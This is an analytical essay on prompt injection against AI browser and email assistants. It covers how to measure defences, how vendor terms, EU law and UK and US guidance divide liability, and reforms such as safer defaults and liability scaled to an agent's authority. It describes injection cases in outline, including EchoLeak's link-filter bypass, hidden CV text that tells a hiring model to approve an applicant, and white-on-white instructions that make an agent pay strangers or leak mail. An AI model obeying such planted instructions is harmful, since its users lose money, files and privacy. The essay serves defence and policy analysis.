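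For ordinary code, AI-run defence seems likely to keep pace with attackers in the most widely used programs that update themselves, but to fall behind in nearly everything else. Better measurements could change that view, such as running the same model with the same budget on each new version of a program. If the model finds fewer serious flaws each time, the risk at that level of effort is falling. Total flaw counts can't show this when they combine results from stronger models and larger budgets.

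Another would use the overlap between independent searches, a method that biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are the same, the estimated total is:

```
100 × 80 / 40 = 200 flaws
```

The two searches together have found 140 of an estimated total of about 200 flaws, leaving about 60. Two models with similar blind spots would find too many of the same flaws, making the estimated total too low, so the searches should differ as much as possible. If repeated estimates of the number left fell towards zero, attackers would be running out of flaws to find. It would also be useful to know what share of devices have a fix on the day the first attack using a flaw appears. Counts of published patches don't measure this, as Anthropic acknowledges on its dashboard.

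The best single measure of defence against persuasion would be the cost to a skilled outsider of producing one working prompt injection against a finished product. Testers whom the vendor doesn't pay would measure it every year, and they would include the cost of repeated attempts, since real attackers keep trying. If the cost rose while the vendor's spending stayed level, retraining would be making lasting progress. If the cost stayed level while spending rose, the extra spending would only be maintaining the existing level of protection.

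## Who answers for the risk that remains?

Some prompt injections will get through however hard they become to produce, and if the agent pays a stranger or deletes a folder, the user loses the money or files. But the vendor chooses the model, its permissions, which actions need confirmation and which features are on by default. The user can change some of these settings but can't test the model or see the hidden text that misleads it.

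One common principle is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, since this gives them a reason to prevent the next one. For prompt injection, that party is usually the vendor, which can add a confirmation step for millions of people with one update. But a user who switches off every confirmation and tells an agent to deal with the whole inbox also makes a loss more likely.

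### How the terms divide responsibility

The 13 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* puts most of the responsibility on the user. Users decide what access and authority to give the company's agents, and they are responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf. They must set appropriate limits and review the agents' actions. If an agent buys something, the user is responsible for the transaction and must promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider. Users also connect outside apps at their own risk.

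The words "on your behalf" leave some room for argument. A user could claim that an agent which paid a thief was acting on the thief's behalf. OpenAI could reply that the agent used access the user had granted. The service terms don't mention prompt injection, so a court would have to decide.

Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* makes users responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". The page, which is not a contract, also calls the feature experimental and warns of prompt injection. According to The Decoder, Auto Browse does ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase or posts on social media.

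Microsoft's Copilot terms of October 2025 went further by making users "solely responsible" for actions they requested and for any consequences. Users also had to cover Microsoft's costs if their use of Copilot led to a claim against the company. The terms described Copilot as for entertainment purposes only, but Microsoft later told ITPro that this line needed updating.

Vendors accept some risks. OpenAI protects business customers against claims that its models' output infringes someone's copyright, unless the customer ignored or disabled OpenAI's safety features. The service terms contain no similar promise to consumers whose agent leaks their email.

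Vendors often say the user's role is to stay in control. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described a "Watch Mode" for Atlas that helps users stay aware while the agent works on sensitive sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, says that the safeguards "don't eliminate all risks". It tells users to monitor the agent, which assumes that people supervise well. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still let through 40 per cent of the actions nobody had requested.

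### Is an injection a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report certain attacks since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties, including secure design, start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

Whether the Act covers an assistant depends partly on where the software runs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, an app that people install on their own device is a product under the Act, but software that they only access remotely is not. A browser assistant combines the two, because the browser runs on the user's computer and the model usually runs on a server. The Act also counts remote processing as part of a product if the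 manufacturer designed it and the product needs it for one of its functions, so the Act probably covers Gemini in Chrome as a whole. The answer is less clear for a small browser maker that sends its users' requests to another company's model.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions fits this definition well, and David C calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability. But from December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the general tendency counted as one, nobody could lawfully sell an assistant that reads email, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

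A more workable reading would treat the incomplete link filter that EchoLeak exploited as a vulnerability, which Microsoft had to repair. It would treat the model's general susceptibility to manipulation as a risk, which Microsoft had to assess and limit, for example through safe default settings and a smaller attack surface. This reading is untested, and someone would have to decide when a wording that works reliably against one product counts as a separate vulnerability rather than part of the general risk.

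The reporting duty has a narrower trigger. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the rules for the reporting platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. EchoLeak would not have qualified, because the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests. If a browser maker learned that a hidden instruction had emptied a real customer's mailbox, and the weakness counted as a vulnerability, it would have to send three reports:

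1. An early warning within 24 hours.
2. A fuller notification, with a first assessment, within 72 hours.
3. A final report no later than 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page mentions only a corrective measure, so the 14 days might never start for a weakness that nobody can fully correct. ENISA's wording includes "mitigating" measures, so a retrained model or a new confirmation step could be enough to start them.

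The Act also requires manufacturers to report severe incidents and inform affected users. These duties apply to products sold before December 2027, including today's browsers. But they begin only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack, so a theft that leaves no trace will go unreported.

### Is it a defect under the Product Liability Directive?

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates manufacturers but doesn't compensate victims. People who are harmed can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, explains that manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless.

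Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the text was corrected so that the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. Jones Day (2026) notes that a substantial modification may bring an older product under the new rules. This could happen when a vendor adds an agent to a browser that people installed years ago. In June, Faegre Drinker reported that many countries were making little progress on their national laws. Where the national law is late, a consumer generally can't sue a company on the directive alone.

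Under the test Nohilly summarises, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant could argue that nobody expects an email assistant to obey a stranger. The vendor could reply that no known method prevents every injection and that it had warned its users. The claimant may have a better case if the vendor left out an available protection, such as a payment screen that shows the real recipient. Courts haven't yet settled which argument wins.

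The vendor's terms of service won't help it much in such a case, because the directive doesn't let companies exclude this liability by contract. The directive also doesn't reduce the vendor's liability when a criminal exploited the defect. But a court may reduce the compensation if the user's fault contributed to the damage, so someone who ignored a clear warning could receive less.

The larger obstacle for victims is the kind of damage the directive covers. It includes psychological harm that doctors recognise, damage to property and the destruction of private data, but neither a breach of privacy nor a purely financial loss is enough on its own. Applied to a defective assistant, that would probably mean:

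| What the agent does after an injection | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them for free |
| Opens a window, and rain ruins the floor | Yes, as damage to property |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data is for professional use |
| Copies a private mailbox | Not for the loss of privacy alone |
| Pays a stranger | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |

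The directive therefore offers least to victims of data theft and fraudulent payments, the two harms that researchers warn about most. These victims would have to rely on other areas of law, such as data protection or contract, where the vendor's terms may matter more.

### The AI Act's narrower reach

The EU's AI Act has the wording that best fits prompt injection. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand unauthorised third parties who try to change their use or output by exploiting vulnerabilities, and it mentions inputs designed to make a model err. But those duties don't apply yet, and an ordinary email or browser assistant usually isn't a high-risk system. The category covers uses such as recruitment, so it would include the employer's model in David C's example, where a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

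Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties. They must test their models against attack, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty is mainly meant to protect the model itself, for example from theft. It would be a stretch to read it as a guarantee that users' mailboxes are safe in every product built on the model.

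### Guidance in Britain and the United States

The British authority's advice has no legal force. David C recommends that organisations treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after precautions and that they must manage as they design, build and run a system. He warns buyers to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" injection. He also suggests logging enough to spot an attack in progress, possibly including everything the model receives and produces. Attackers usually have to refine their text, so failed tool calls may give an early warning.

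This advice is meant for security professionals, whose organisations have someone in charge of the risk. In a household, that person is whoever installed the browser, and they have no log to check. The advice is therefore more useful to companies that build consumer assistants than to their users, unless those companies pass the risk on to users in their terms of service.

The United States has also relied mainly on guidance. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST (2026) warned that agents may be open to hijacking, which could undermine consumer confidence. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats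 and that security concerns are holding back their adoption. Respondents wanted the government to provide guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information, none of which would oblige a vendor to change a default setting or compensate anyone.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has stronger powers. It can act against deceptive practices, which might include advertising an assistant as safe when the company knows it isn't. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In a prompt injection case, the main dispute would be whether users could reasonably have avoided the harm. The vendor could point to its warnings and confirmation screens, and the FTC could answer that even careful users can't see instructions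 written in white text on a white background. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws.

Private lawsuits may clarify the law only slowly. The proposed class action against Perplexity concerns the company's own data collection, so it is unlikely to settle who pays when a prompt injection causes harm. Microsoft's Copilot terms require American users to arbitrate disputes and waive class actions, and an arbitrator's decision doesn't set a precedent for later cases.

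### Changing the defaults

The simplest reform would be to ship risky features switched off. OpenAI did this for large organisations, whose administrators had to enable its earlier agent before staff could use it. At home, the person who wants the convenience also decides whether to switch the feature on. Google provides a setting that turns Chrome's agent on or off, but users can't use it to let the agent read train times while keeping it out of a shop where they are logged in.

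Only the dangerous combinations of features need to start switched off. A browser could summarise public pages from the first day and ask before it connects the mailbox. Leaving the safer features on helps answer an objection vendors can raise, that many people never open a settings menu, so a useful feature that starts switched off may never reach those it would help most, such as users with disabilities. Keeping the dangerous combinations off protects people who never chose them, though it does little for those who turn everything on in the first week.

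Separate consent for reading and acting would deal with that group more directly. Atlas had a partial version, a logged-out mode in which the agent worked without the user's accounts. Willison reports that Stuckey recommended this mode for tasks that didn't need the accounts, and advised using the logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. A stricter design would let the agent read for as long as a task required, but it would have to ask once before it could send, buy or delete anything, and the permission would end with the task.

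The argument against this is that people already face too many prompts and approve requests they should refuse. Letting users write their own rules wouldn't solve this, since in Yan's experiment users who wrote their own rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than those who were asked every time. The vendor should therefore choose the boundary and ask only when a task crosses it. Some tasks, such as clearing an inbox, would still become slower, and it seems right that the slowest should be those where an injection could do the most damage.

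### Making the risk visible

Buyers can't compare products while each vendor picks its own test. Under a common method, testers would fix the number of attempts and the attacker's budget, test the finished product with its safeguards on, and let the attackers adapt. The attacks have to change every year, so testers would run last year's product alongside the new one to keep the scores comparable.

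A large vendor can afford such tests more easily than two people who have written a browser extension. Requiring every developer to pay for weeks of expert attacks might therefore leave the market to the biggest companies. Developers who build on someone else's model could rely on the model maker's results and test only what they have added, such as new tools. The full test could apply only to agents that many people use or that can spend money. Published results might help criminals choose a target, but testers can publish success rates without the attack texts, and criminals can run their own tests anyway.

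The Cyber Resilience Act is a start on incident reporting, but it leaves out many services that run entirely on a vendor's website, and reports of near misses will be voluntary once ENISA's platform accepts them. Vendors could fairly complain that they block huge numbers of injections and that reporting each one would bury the important cases. A duty to report only attacks that changed or leaked something would avoid this.

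Investigators also need records to tell an injection from an ordinary mistake. OpenAI's earlier agent gave business customers a log of conversations but not of individual actions, such as what the agent did on its virtual computer. Full logs would add a risk, because someone could steal the copy of everything the model read. A short-lived record of tool calls, with the source of each important value, would let investigators answer most of their questions while storing much less private text.

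### Liability that grows with authority

The most direct way to correct the mismatch would be to make a vendor's liability rise with the authority its product can use. The maker of a tool that only summarises public pages would owe little. A vendor that lets an agent make payments would refund any payment an injection caused, up to the limit it had set for the agent. Suppose one user in 10,000 loses $500 in a year:

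```
cost per user per year = 1/10,000 × $500 = $0.05
```

These figures are invented, but they show what the rule would do. If the risk is as small as a vendor believes, covering it costs a subscriber almost nothing. If the cost alarms the vendor, it has a good reason to lower the limit or improve the confirmation screen, which it can do far more easily than its customers can. American law has long capped what cardholders owe for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, and this has not stopped banks from issuing cards. It is less clear whether the $50 cap protects someone who willingly gave the card to an agent.

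Critics of strict liability expect fraud and carelessness. A customer who regrets a purchase could blame a prompt injection, and one who is sure of a refund may stop checking. Vendors could record where each payment instruction came from, and could refuse to pay if the customer had switched off the safeguards. OpenAI's copyright protection for businesses already has a similar exception. Small developers would struggle most, because one bad week could bankrupt them. They could give their software less authority, buy insurance or leave payments to a larger company that accepts the liability, but each choice would make their product less attractive than a big vendor's.

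Refunds work less well for stolen data than for stolen money, because a leaked secret can't be made private again and a court would struggle to put a price on ten years of private email. The owner may never discover the theft or trace it to the assistant, and a vendor that expects few claims has little financial reason to prevent it. For private data, limits on what an agent can read and where it can send the results matter more than compensation.
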